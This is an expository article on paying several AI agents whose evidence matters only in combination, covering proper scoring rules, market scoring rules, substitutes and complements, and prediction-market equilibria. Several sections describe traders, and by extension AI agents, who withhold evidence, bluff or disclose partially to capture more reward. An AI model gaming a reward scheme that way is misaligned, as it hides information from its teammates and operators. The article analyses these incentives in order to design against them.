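# Rewarding multiple AI agents whose evidence is only valuable in combination

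## Evidence that is worth more together than apart

Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which are programs that run on large language models and can search, read and act with some independence. The evidence is then divided too. For example, one agent may read a contract and another the invoices, while the question depends on both. Anyone who rewards these agents, whether with money, points or the numerical reward used to train a model, has to decide what each contribution was worth. This is fairly simple when the contributions have separate values that add up, but much harder when a piece of evidence means little alone and settles the question once combined with another.

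*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. If there are two types of connector, and the order and the delivery are each equally likely to be either type, independently of each other, then neither agent alone can do better than chance at judging whether the delivery was wrong, but anyone who sees both facts can tell for certain.

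Suppose the answer is worth $100 to the seller. Paying each agent what its fact would have fetched alone gives both agents nothing. Paying each agent the value that would be lost without its fact gives them $100 each, which is twice what the answer is worth in total. An equal split seems natural, though mostly because the two agents are in identical positions. If one fact had some value alone or were harder to find, it would no longer be clear what the natural split is.

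Language-model agents often do badly when they have to pool evidence. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks on a pattern from social psychology. The facts that every agent has favour a wrong option, and the facts that individual agents hold point to the right one. In one task, four agents choose among three destinations. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge could still be usable given either fact alone, but the two together rule it out. Across 15 models, groups with split evidence were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time.

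In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched contracts, company filings, biomedical papers and software code for decisive facts. For each task, they isolated a minimal set that supports the right decision only when every fact is present. Splitting these facts among a team of agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. This gap measures how well agents communicate, and better payment is only one possible way to narrow it.

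### Forecasts and scores

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) supplies most of the theory. Its model has an event to predict, such as whether the delivery was wrong, and several signals. A signal is a piece of evidence that one agent holds, formally a random variable that bears on the event alone or jointly with other signals. The prior is the probability of the event before anyone looks at a signal, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The model assumes that agents know the probability of each combination of signals and outcome, so an agent that sees its signal can work out the correct posterior. Real language models only approximate this.

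An operator who pays for probability forecasts needs a proper scoring rule, which pays the most in expectation when the forecaster reports its true belief. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an investor who asks an analyst whether a project will succeed. The analyst reports a probability r, and the investor later pays 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the chance is 75% and reports it gets 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, and reporting 100% yields either 100 or nothing, for an average of 75. Honesty is therefore best for an analyst who cares only about the average payment, but Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would prefer the guaranteed 75.

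Another proper rule, the log score, is more convenient for comparing pieces of evidence. It is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave the true outcome a probability of 1/4 scores −2, one who gave it 1/2 scores −1, and one who was certain and right scores 0. Each doubling of the probability on the truth therefore gains one point, and the unit is the bit. (The word also means a signal that is either 0 or 1. The context usually makes clear which is meant.)

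Both kinds of measure have been used to train language models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies proper scoring rules to models that state their confidence along with an answer. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents in bits for helping their teammates identify the correct option. If an agent's question gets a truthful reply that raises the probability two teammates each assign to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2, the question has a potential value of two bits. The difficulty with the connectors also arises here, because one message may contain several statements whose combined value is not the sum of their separate values.

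### The value of a set of signals

The value of a set of signals S, written v(S), is the expected improvement over the prior's score for a forecaster who knows every signal in S. The empty set has value zero. Chen and Waggoner define value for decisions in general, as the average utility of the best choice given the signals. Subtracting the utility of the best choice given only the prior yields v(S).

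Chen and Waggoner show that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, under which the forecaster reports a belief and receives the utility that results from the best decision for that belief. They also prove that further evidence never lowers the expected value, but the rate at which it grows varies.

Signals are substitutes when the added value of each one falls as more of the others are in hand. In symbols, for any set S inside a larger set T, and any signal i outside both,

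v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

Signals are complements when the inequality runs the other way:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

Two signals are substitutes if their combined value is at most the sum of their separate values, and complements if it is at least that sum.

Chen and Waggoner illustrate the difference with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements. Each is only loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together, because relative humidity is then high.

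The same definitions can also be stated in terms of uncertainty. For the log score, the measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The value of a set of signals S is the uncertainty it removes about the event E, v(S) = H(E) − H(E | S), where H(E | S) is the average uncertainty left once S is known. A substitute removes less uncertainty the more one already knows, and a complement removes more. The same holds for other proper scoring rules, each with its own measure of uncertainty.

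A team may need two facts that are not complements. Suppose a question has two unrelated halves and each of two agents knows the answer to one half. The team needs both answers, but neither makes the other more valuable, so their values add up. The minimal sets that Park and colleagues construct are therefore sure to contain indispensable facts, but not necessarily complements.

### The XOR pair and the AND pair

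Two small examples can be worked out completely. Both have two agents, who each see one fair bit independent of the other's.

In the XOR ("exclusive or") pair, the event is that the two bits differ. This is the connector case, with a wrong delivery as the event. The prior is 1/2, so there is one bit of uncertainty at the start. An agent that sees only one of the bits still gives the event a probability of 1/2, whether that bit is 0 or 1, so either signal alone is worth 0. Both signals together leave no uncertainty, so the pair is worth 1 bit, all of which is gained when the second signal joins the first.

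In the AND pair, the event is that both bits are 1. For example, two servers are each as likely to be down as up, and an outage happens only if both are down. Two monitoring agents each see a different server. The prior probability of an outage is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 0.811 bits. Half the time, an agent finds its server up, and an outage is impossible. The other half, it finds its server down, the probability of an outage rises to 1/2, and one bit of uncertainty remains. On average, 0.5 bits remain, so one signal alone is worth 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The other signal removes the remaining 0.5 bits.

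These values are averages, so an honest agent can still lose on a particular day. If its server is down, the agent raises its forecast of an outage from 25% to 50%. If the other server then turns out to be up, the agent scores 0.585 bits worse than if it had repeated the prior.

For contrast, the table includes a pair of substitutes, two sensors that monitor the same machine. The machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All values are in bits and follow from the formula above.

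| Pair | Prior | One signal alone | What the other signal adds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR pair | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND pair | 1/4 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.811 |
| Two 70% sensors | 1/2 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.219 |

Chen and Waggoner prove that this pattern holds generally under the log score. Signals that are independent of each other are complements, while signals connected only through the event, like the readings of the two sensors, are substitutes.

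AI researchers often call this phenomenon "synergy" and its opposite "redundancy". Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that such claims should rest on a formal accounting of which information comes from one source, which is repeated across several sources, and which is available only when sources are combined. They add that synergy is fragile because the failure of a single element can destroy it.

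The XOR pair is the canonical example of synergy in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012). The AND pair's synergy depends on the convention used. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) puts it at 0.189 bits, the value of both signals minus the two separate values. Riedl and Rosas describe a common convention that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the separate values, but warn that it may not suit every setting. Calculating with that convention gives the AND pair 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Payment rules need not depend on this choice, since the values in the table are the same under either convention.

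### The same signals under another decision

Whether pieces of evidence are complements depends on the decision they inform as well as on the signals themselves. Chen and Waggoner's commuter needed both temperature and dew point to judge the chance of rain, but may find them substitutes when choosing how warmly to dress. Similarly, the share prices of two technology companies are plausibly substitutes for someone deciding whether to invest in the whole sector, and complements for someone deciding which of the two companies to buy.

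The AND pair can also become worth less together than apart if the decision changes. Suppose the operator of the two servers must decide whether to start a job that earns 1/4 if at least one server is up and loses 3/4 if both are down. On the prior, the job's expected gain is zero. If one agent reports that its server is up, the operator starts the job and earns 1/4. If the agent reports that its server is down, the job has a negative expected gain and the operator doesn't start it. One report is therefore worth 1/8. With both reports, the operator can start the job whenever either server is up, which is three quarters of the time, so the value rises to 3/16. The second report adds only 1/16. Chen and Waggoner present the mirror image of this case, with an event that happens when either bit is 1, and get the same numbers.

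The second signal is worth more than the first under the log score. It is worth only half as much as the first in a go-or-no-go choice, like the one an AI verifier makes when it accepts or rejects an answer. The values differ because the log score rewards removing all remaining doubt, while the operator needs to know of only one working server.

Whoever designs the payment can therefore sometimes turn complements into substitutes by choosing what to score. This is attractive because complements can give traders in a prediction market a reason to delay. But no choice of decision turns the XOR pair into substitutes in any useful sense, because one bit alone never changes the forecast. Chen and Waggoner's general results on designing for substitutes are mostly negative.

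Agents can also pass on only part of what they know, so Chen and Waggoner distinguish three versions of each definition. The weak version compares only whole signals. The moderate version also covers any part or summary of a signal, such as whether a barometer reads above or below 30. The strong version covers noisy reports as well.

Their example of the difference is a question in two parts. Both agents know the answer to one part, and each holds one of two bits whose XOR is the answer to the other. A correct guess earns 1.1 points on the duplicated part and 1 point on the XOR part. One agent's whole signal raises the expected score by 0.55 points over blind guessing, and the other's adds 0.5, so the signals count as weak substitutes. If the prizes are swapped, the gains become 0.5 and 0.55, and the signals count as weak complements. Neither label holds if an agent may send only the duplicated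 answer or only its XOR bit. Language-model agents make this sort of selection all the time, because they write summaries of what they have read.

### Revealing, gathering and dividing credit

An operator might want a payment rule to get agents to reveal the evidence they hold, to get them to gather evidence in the first place, and to divide the credit fairly. A rule can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

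Revealing concerns evidence that an agent already has. Proper scoring rules were designed to reward honest reporting, but by a single forecaster whose probability is all the operator needs. The agent that knows which connector the customer ordered can honestly report 50%, earn no more than it would have by reporting the prior, and never mention the connector.

Gathering evidence is costly, and Liu and Saona observe that a proper scoring rule may pay too little to make research worthwhile. Suppose their analyst starts at 50%, and research would move that belief to either 75% or 25%. Under the quadratic rule above, research raises expected pay from 75 to 81.25. If it costs 10, the analyst will skip it and truthfully report 50%.

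Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, studied which proper rule gives the strongest incentive when payments must stay within a fixed range. For a single quantity, payment under the best rule depends only on the outcome and on which side of the prior the forecast is on. With a prior of 50%, the investor would pay 100 if the outcome is the one the analyst called more likely, and nothing otherwise. By this calculation, research raises the analyst's expected pay from 50 to 75. That gain of 25 compares with 6.25 under the quadratic rule, which has the same maximum payment.

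Gathering evidence is even harder when the pieces are complements, because the return on one agent's work depends on the work of the others. Looking up a connector is worth nothing if only one agent does it, but a full bit if the other has already looked and will share what it found. So two agents, each rewarded for what it adds, may both do nothing, because neither gains by looking alone.

Dividing credit fairly means deciding what share of the result each agent deserves. A reward for the whole system does not settle this, because it need not reveal what each agent contributed. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) takes up this classical observation for teams of language models. One common standard of fairness is symmetry, which requires equal rewards for two agents who improve every possible group equally. The Shapley value meets that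 standard by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join.

Fair shares can conflict with the other aims, though. In *Mechanisms for Data Sharing in Collaborative Causal Inference (Extended Version)* (2024), a reward scheme that gets participants to share as much data as possible no longer does so once its designers adjust it for Shapley-style fairness. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (2019) describes a crowdsourcing case in which workers are supposed to pass a task on to others. Because the Shapley value splits the reward equally among workers who supply the same data, a worker gets a larger reward by not passing the task on.

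The connector agents face the same conflict once lookups have a cost. Suppose the answer is worth 1, and the lookup costs one agent 0.6 and the other 0.3. The work is worth doing, since the total cost is 0.9. But the two facts contribute equally, so symmetry gives each agent 0.5, and the agent whose lookup costs 0.6 will decline.

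## Scoring agents one after another

A scoring rule for one forecaster can pay a whole team if the agents take turns revising a single forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this arrangement, the market scoring rule, for prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. The operator publishes a starting forecast, usually the prior, and agents take turns replacing the current forecast with their own until the market closes. Once the outcome is known, each agent receives the score of its forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so an agent that made the forecast worse owes the operator money.

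Let s(r) be the score of a forecast r, given what actually happened. Suppose the operator starts at r₀, agent Alice moves the forecast to r₁, and agent Bob moves it to r₂. Alice receives s(r₁) − s(r₀) and Bob receives s(r₂) − s(r₁). The s(r₁) terms cancel, so the total is s(r₂) − s(r₀). With more agents, all the intermediate scores cancel, so the operator pays only for the improvement from the starting forecast to the last one. If the last forecast makes full use of every signal, the average total is the value of the whole set of signals.

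The operator's total payment is also limited. Under the log score, if the starting forecast gives n outcomes equal probability, the operator pays at most log₂ n bits in total, or one bit for a yes-or-no question, however many agents take part.

In the connector case, suppose one bit is worth $100. Alice, who knows what the customer ordered, goes first and shows Bob the order. The forecast stays at 50%, so she earns nothing. Bob, who knows what arrived, compares the two and moves the forecast to 0% or 100%, which earns him $100. The total matches the value of the answer, unlike the $0 or $200 that the simpler methods would pay. But if Bob had gone first, Alice would have earned the whole $100. When Alice goes first, she also has to show Bob the order itself, because her forecast is 50% whatever the customer ordered, so he can't infer the order from it.

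With the AND pair, the agent who reports first earns something, but less than the other agent. The table gives the payments, in bits, when Alice reports first and both agents are honest. The starting forecast of an outage is 25%.

| Servers | Probability | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 1/4 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Only Alice's down | 1/4 | −0.585 | +1 | 0.415 |
| Alice's up | 1/2 | +0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |
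| Average | | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.811 |

An honest agent's average payment is the value its evidence adds to what earlier agents disclosed. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove this for the log score in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. They call this value the "conditional mutual information" between the new evidence and the event, which is how much the evidence reduces uncertainty about the event, on average, for someone who already knows the earlier disclosures.

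### The Alice-Bob-Alice game

An agent with only one turn does best to report honestly. It cannot affect the forecast it replaces, and a proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the highest expected score. An agent with two turns can influence what others do in between. The simplest case has three turns, in the order Alice, Bob, Alice.

In the AND pair, Alice earns 0.311 bits if she reports honestly on her first turn. Bob then earns 0.500, and Alice has nothing to add on her second turn. If she instead repeats the starting forecast of 25%, Bob earns the 0.311, and Alice can then combine his report with what she knows about her own server and earn 0.500. She therefore waits, which earns her an extra 0.189 bits. This is exactly the amount by which the two signals together are worth more than the sum of their separate values.

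The XOR pair gives an even stronger reason to wait if the agents show each other their bits. Alice earns 0 if she discloses hers at once and 1 if she waits for Bob's. The two sensors that monitor the same machine are substitutes. With them, she earns 0.119 bits by speaking first and only 0.100 by waiting, so she speaks first.

All these cases follow from the fixed total. Alice has the last turn, and by then she can work out everything relevant, so the final forecast is the same whatever she did earlier. She earns whatever Bob doesn't, so she wants his signal to add as little as possible. She does this by telling him everything if their signals are substitutes and nothing if they are complements.

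Alice could also lie. Chen and colleagues study a two-coin version of the AND pair, with "heads" in place of "down". On her first turn, Alice can either be honest or pretend to have seen heads. In the server version, pretending means reporting 50%, as though her server were down, when it is up. If Bob believes her and his own server is down, he concludes that there is an outage and moves the forecast to 100%. Alice knows that an outage is impossible, so she moves it to 0%. Her payment for this correction has no limit, because the log score of a forecast that was certain and wrong is minus infinity.

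So Bob can't trust Alice's report. With fair coins, Alice follows the honest strategy two thirds of the time and pretends the rest of the time, according to the formula Chen and colleagues derive. When Bob's own server is down and Alice reports 50%, he moves only to 75%. Alice's average score then works out to 0.415 bits. This is more than the 0.311 she would earn by being honest with a trusting Bob, but less than the 0.500 from waiting, which the rules of this game don't allow.

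### When agents disclose and when they delay

The general results concern equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chen and colleagues worked out two important cases under the log score. In one, the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. For example, several customers each bought an item from the same batch, and each knows only whether their own item broke within a month. The chance of breaking is 1% if the materials were good and 10% if they were poor. When signals are independent in this way, the only equilibrium is for everyone to report honestly at the first opportunity.

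In the other case, the signals are unconditionally independent and the outcome depends on them, like votes in an election. Chen and colleagues show that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium if any trader has more than one turn. If the market has no fixed last turn, there is no equilibrium in which the traders disclose everything in a finite number of trades, because whoever was about to reveal the last of the information would gain by bluffing and trading again later.

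Four years later, *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, by Gao, Zhang and Chen, showed that when signals are independent and the number of turns is limited, equilibria exist and all of them involve traders delaying what they reveal. The trader whose last turn comes later reveals nothing until the other has finished.

This makes a late turn valuable in itself. Suppose an outage happens exactly when three servers are all down, and three agents each monitor one of them. Each server is as likely to be down as up, independently of the others. Under the log score, the first agent to report earns 0.138 bits on average, the second earns 0.156, and the last earns 0.250. The three signals are equally informative, so the agents' rewards differ only because of the order in which they report.

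Chen and Waggoner replaced the assumptions about independence with the broader ideas of substitutes and complements. Their theorems use the strong versions of the definitions, which also cover noisy and partial reports, and require them to be strict, meaning that added value must fall or rise rather than stay level. If the signals are strict, strong substitutes, every equilibrium has immediate disclosure, for any set of traders and any order of turns. Traders disclose in the order of their first turns, each before the next trader's first turn. If the signals are strict, strong complements, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium has maximal delay. Traders disclose in the order of their last turns, and each stays silent until the previous one has finished.

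A perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires each trader to act sensibly even after an unexpected move by someone else. The delay theorem requires this because a trader who stays silent gains only if the others then disclose their signals. Without this condition, Bob could threaten to withhold his signal if Alice stays silent, even though he would have no reason to follow through.

The converses also hold. If signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of turns for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has immediate disclosure. If they are not strong complements, there is some set of traders and order of turns for which no such equilibrium has maximal delay. The proofs use the Alice-Bob-Alice game. When signals are not strong substitutes, Alice can disclose partially in a way that leaves Bob's signal less to add than full disclosure would. Their total reward is fixed, so she gets the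 difference.

For immediate disclosure, the proof of the main theorem works backwards from the end of the market:

1. On their last turn, traders report honestly, since they have no later turn to profit from.
2. Now consider a trader who has one more turn after the present one. Anything withheld now will come out on that later turn, after other traders have disclosed their own signals.
3. With substitutes, the withheld part will be worth less by then, so the trader does better to disclose everything now.
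4. The same argument applies to the turn before that, and so on back to the start.

For complements, the comparison in the third step goes the other way. The withheld part will be worth more later, so the trader waits.

All four theorems assume that signals are distinguishable, meaning that any two different combinations of signal values lead to different probabilities of the event. This lets traders infer what others know from their forecasts. The XOR pair violates this assumption because either bit alone leaves the forecast at 50%. The AND pair violates it too, because if one server is up, the probability of an outage is zero whatever the state of the other. The theorem on delay therefore doesn't strictly cover the AND pair, but its conclusion still holds there. By direct calculation, Bob earns 0.311 bits if Alice reveals nothing about her server and more if she reveals anything.

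Chen and Waggoner extend their analysis to contests in which participants take turns improving a machine-learning model, and each receives a reward equal to the reduction they make in the model's error on test data. By the same reasoning, AI agents that take turns editing a shared answer and are rewarded for each improvement would have a reason to hold back complementary evidence until the others had contributed. This assumes that the agents plan ahead and have a good idea of what kind of evidence the others hold.

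Jian and Sami tested the theory on people in laboratory markets. As Gao and colleagues describe the experiment, participants' signals were either independent, which corresponds to complements, or independent only once the outcome was fixed, which corresponds to substitutes. Participants knew the order of trading in advance in some markets, while others had no set order. The results confirmed the predictions of Chen and colleagues when the order was set. Gao and colleagues take this to suggest that behavior depends critically on whether participants reason about one another's private information. If so, language-model agents that never consider what their teammates know may report at once, even when they would gain by waiting according to the theory.

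### Changing the payments

Shrinking the payments for later turns can encourage agents to disclose their evidence early. Chen and colleagues propose a discounted market scoring rule, which multiplies each payment by a factor that falls as the market goes on. They analyze two traders who take turns indefinitely and hold independent signals. In every equilibrium, the forecast approaches the one that both signals together would justify, and the gap shrinks exponentially, though the traders may still bluff along the way.

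For the AND pair, waiting stops being better than reporting honestly right away once Alice's later payment falls below about 62% of its full size. No discount helps with the XOR pair, because Alice earns nothing by going first and something by waiting. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that at least one of the signals has some value alone.

The designer can also choose a different scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner show that the choice can matter even between two standard rules. Suppose a machine works with 90% probability, and two inspectors each judge its condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. One bad report lowers the probability that the machine works to 69%, and two lower it to 36%. Under the log score, one inspector's report is worth 0.105 bits and the other's adds 0.085, so the reports are substitutes. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of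 100, one report is worth 1.5 and the other adds 1.9, so the same reports are complements.

Whether a scoring rule makes signals substitutes or complements depends on where it rewards a change of belief most. To produce substitutes, a rule should be very sensitive to changes near the prior and less sensitive further away, so that the first piece of evidence to arrive earns the most. But Chen and Waggoner show that some signals are complements under every proper scoring rule. One example is two independent bits when agents must predict their XOR, if both bits have the same probability of being 1 and that probability is between 25% and 75%. Apart from trivial cases, no signals are moderate or strong substitutes under every rule. It is generally easier to design a rule that makes signals complements than one that makes them substitutes.

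*Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (Anunrojwong, 2018) identifies which signals are complements under every scoring rule. When the signals are bits that jointly determine a yes-or-no event, with every combination possible and every bit relevant, they are complements under every rule only if the event is the XOR of the bits or its negation. For some other events, at least one rule keeps the signals from being complements, but no rule makes them substitutes, so the designer still fails.

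Anunrojwong gives a method to find a suitable rule or prove that none exists. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex curve, which shows an honest forecaster's average score at each possible belief. A given set of signals can produce only certain beliefs, so the unknowns are the heights of the curve at those points. Linear inequalities in these heights ensure that the curve is convex and that each signal adds less as others accumulate. One further inequality rules out a flat curve, which would reward every forecast equally. A computer can then solve the problem as a linear program. The number of unknowns can grow exponentially with the number of signals, but stays manageable when the signals are interchangeable.

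Anunrojwong tested the linear program on five independent bits, each with a one-third chance of being 1, and all 64 events that depend only on how many bits are 1. The program found a suitable rule for only 10 of these events. The list omits the event that all five bits are 1, although Anunrojwong proves separately that independent bits can always be made substitutes for such an event. The same rule also works for the opposite event, so the correct count is at least 12, but a designer would still fail for most of the events.

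The AND pair is one of the cases that can work. Suppose the rule depends only on whether the forecast of an outage is above or below 25%. It deducts 3 points if the forecast was below 25% and an outage happened, and 1 point if the forecast was above 25% and no outage happened. Under the prior, the expected deduction is 0.75 points on either side. Knowing one server's state reduces this to 0.25, and knowing both reduces it to zero. The first signal is therefore worth 0.5 points and the second only 0.25. If Alice has to choose between full disclosure and silence, she now prefers to disclose.

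### Disclosing part of a signal

But Alice has more choices than that. The method in Anunrojwong's thesis produces weak substitutes, a condition that compares only whole signals, while the theorem on immediate disclosure requires strong substitutes. The rule with the two deductions is an example where the difference matters.

Suppose Alice can commit in advance to a policy that Bob knows. When her server is down, she says so two thirds of the time and otherwise stays silent. When it is up, she is always silent. After a silence, Bob therefore puts the probability that her server is down at 25%. Even if his own server is down, the probability of an outage is then only 25%. At that probability, it makes no difference which side of the line the forecast is on, so his signal adds nothing. Bob earns points only when Alice announces that her server is down, which happens a third of the time, and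 he then earns 0.5 points on average. His overall average is 1/6 of a point, which leaves Alice with 0.583 of the total 0.75, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure.

*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of strategy in general and connects it to Bayesian persuasion, a theory about someone who decides which evidence to reveal to influence another person's choice. In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, Alice tries to lead Bob to forecasts that leave her the largest possible gain on her last turn.

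Anunrojwong and colleagues first solve a version of the game in which Alice commits to a disclosure policy, as in the example. They then show that, for a smooth scoring rule, her best policy is also part of an equilibrium of the ordinary market, up to a negligible error, even though nothing binds her to it there. A market can thus settle into partial disclosure without any agreement. They give efficient methods for finding the best policy only in restricted cases, such as when Alice's signal has a small, fixed number of possible values and the scoring rule is sufficiently smooth, and they leave the general three-turn game unsolved.

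An agent whose signal has several components can earn more by disclosing them at different times. In the earlier two-part question, Alice and Bob both know the answer to one part, and the answer to the other is the XOR of their private bits. Each part is worth 1 bit. If Alice discloses everything on her first turn, she earns 1 bit for the shared answer and Bob earns 1 bit for completing the XOR. If she holds everything back until the end, Bob earns the bit for the shared answer and she earns the one for the XOR. Her best strategy is to announce the shared answer at once and disclose her XOR bit last, which earns her both bits provided that Bob still discloses his own XOR bit, for which he earns nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck cite their earlier work showing that even an agent with a single bit can want to release part of it immediately and the rest at the end.

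### One turn each

An operator can prevent strategic delay by giving each agent exactly one turn. Anunrojwong and colleagues note that honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other agents do. The operator also needs to fix the order of turns. Chen and colleagues consider a game in which two traders, Alice and Bob, each have one turn and Alice decides who goes first. If the signals are independent, there is an equilibrium in which she lets Bob go first whatever her signal is.

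Giving each agent a single turn in a fixed order stops agents from delaying their reports, but an agent still has no reason to obtain a signal that won't earn it a reward. With the XOR pair, the agent who goes first can honestly report 50% without looking at its bit, so if looking takes any effort, neither agent looks.

The AND pair can fail in the same way. Suppose checking a server costs the equivalent of 0.35 bits. Checking both would be worthwhile, since the total cost is 0.7 and the total value is 0.811. But the agent who goes first would earn only 0.311, so it doesn't check. If the other agent checked alone, it would also earn only 0.311, so it doesn't check either. If the operator instead drew the order at random after the checks, each agent would expect to earn 0.406, the average over both orders, and would be willing to check if it expected the other to check too.

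## When a reported probability hides the evidence behind it

Sequential scoring can fail even when every agent looks up its fact and reports honestly at the first opportunity. In the XOR pair, either bit alone leaves the forecast at 50%. If the agents exchange only probabilities, both report 50% however many turns they have, and neither can tell which bit the other saw. The operator pays nothing and doesn't learn the answer, although the two bits together determine it. This problem differs from delay, in which agents withhold information that their forecasts could convey.

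*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) describes the problem in a market for a security, a contract that pays $1 only if a stated event happens. Its price is the market's probability for the event. One agent sees a bit x, another sees a bit y, and the security pays if the two are equal. If the bits are fair and independent, the price stays at 50 cents, because neither bit alone changes the probability that they match.

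The price moves when Conitzer raises the probability that y is 1 slightly, to 51%. If x is 1, the agent who sees x now values the security at 51 cents and buys; if x is 0, the agent values it at 49 cents and sells. The other agent infers x from the direction of the price change and moves the price to $0 or $1.

The whole message depends on a one-cent movement, so rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% would erase it. The order matters too. The agent who sees y still values the security at 50 cents, because x is a fair bit. If that agent goes first and each agent has only one turn, the price ends at 49 or 51 cents. Even when the agent who sees x goes first, the payments are lopsided. With the log score and one bit worth $100, that agent earns about 3 cents on average and the other earns the remaining $99.97.

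A trade that carries information can also mislead. Conitzer supposes that the first agent trades backwards, selling when x is 1 and buying when x is 0. If the second agent assumes the trade is honest, it drives the price to the wrong extreme. The first agent can then buy a security worth $1 for almost nothing, or sell a worthless one for almost $1. Under the same log score, the false report costs the first agent only about 9 cents on average. The first agent needs a second turn to profit from this, so limiting each agent to one turn prevents it.

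### Which questions let a market pool its evidence

The operator can sometimes fix a stuck price by asking a further question. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, give the example of a market on whether a candidate will win a presidential election. A voter in Iowa knows whether the candidate will win the state's early vote. An analyst in Washington knows whether that result will match the national one, but not what the result will be. Both value the election security at 50 cents. If the market also offers a security on the Iowa vote, the voter trades it, and the analyst sees its price move and can then price the election security correctly.

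The second security also changes who gets paid. At $100 a bit, the voter earns $100 on the Iowa question and the analyst earns $100 on the election. The operator pays $200 for an answer worth $100, unless it halves the stakes. The operator also has to know in advance that Iowa matters and be able to check the Iowa result afterwards.

Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan show that a designer who knows how the traders' information is structured can always build a single security that reveals all of it. For two bits x and y, a security that pays 2x + y dollars is enough. The first agent moves the price to $0.50 or $2.50, the second moves it to the exact payout, and the operator can work out both bits. A designer who doesn't know the structure may need a prohibitively large number of securities to be sure of learning the answer to even one question.

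The economist Michael Ostrovsky found that trading pools all the evidence when the security is separable. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) restates this general condition. A security is non-separable if, for some prior probabilities and some price v, every trader's estimate equals v in every state that could occur, even though the security is worth something other than v in at least one of those states. Otherwise, it is separable. The XOR security is non-separable because, with fair bits, every trader's estimate is always 50 cents while the true value is $0 or $1.

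Ostrovsky proved that if a security is separable and trading continues forever, the price in every equilibrium converges to the one that all the traders' information together would justify. This holds for any prior, any starting price and any strictly proper scoring rule, because while the price is wrong, at least one trader's own estimate differs from it, and that trader can profit by trading. For every non-separable security, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the traders pool none of their information.

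A security on a yes-or-no event is separable if and only if a number can be assigned to each signal each trader might see so that the sum predicts the event. The numbers for the signals the traders actually see must add up to more than zero whenever the event is true and less than zero whenever it is false. In the AND pair, each agent's number can be +1 if its server is down and −2 if it is up. The total is +2 if both are down and −1 or less otherwise, so the security is separable. No such numbers exist for the XOR pair. The two cases in which the bits differ need positive totals and the two in which they match need negative ones, but each pair of cases uses the same four numbers and must have the same sum.

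Agents in the AND pair have a reason to delay, but the price still reaches the truth if trading continues forever. In the XOR pair, the price can stay wrong forever even if the agents are honest. The price doesn't get stuck in Conitzer's 51% variation, but only because of the particular probabilities. The security is still non-separable, because the definition covers every possible prior and the price of the same security gets stuck when both bits are fair.

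### Agreement without accuracy

An operator can't tell from two agents' matching probabilities whether they have pooled what they know. In the XOR pair, for example, both agents are at 50% before they communicate. Robert Aumann observed in 1976 that two rational agents with the same prior can reach agreement by taking turns stating their estimates. Scott Aaronson later showed that a short exchange can bring them close to agreement, however much information each of them has, but neither result guarantees that the probability they agree on is right.

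*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition under which agents who agree are also accurate, meaning that their forecasts are close to the one they would make after sharing everything. At any point in the agents' conversation, an outsider who hears it can narrow Alice's signal down to some set S and Bob's to some set T, and the possible pairs form a "rectangle". The condition, called rectangle substitutes, requires that within every rectangle, Alice's signal is worth no more to someone who also knows Bob's signal than to the outsider.

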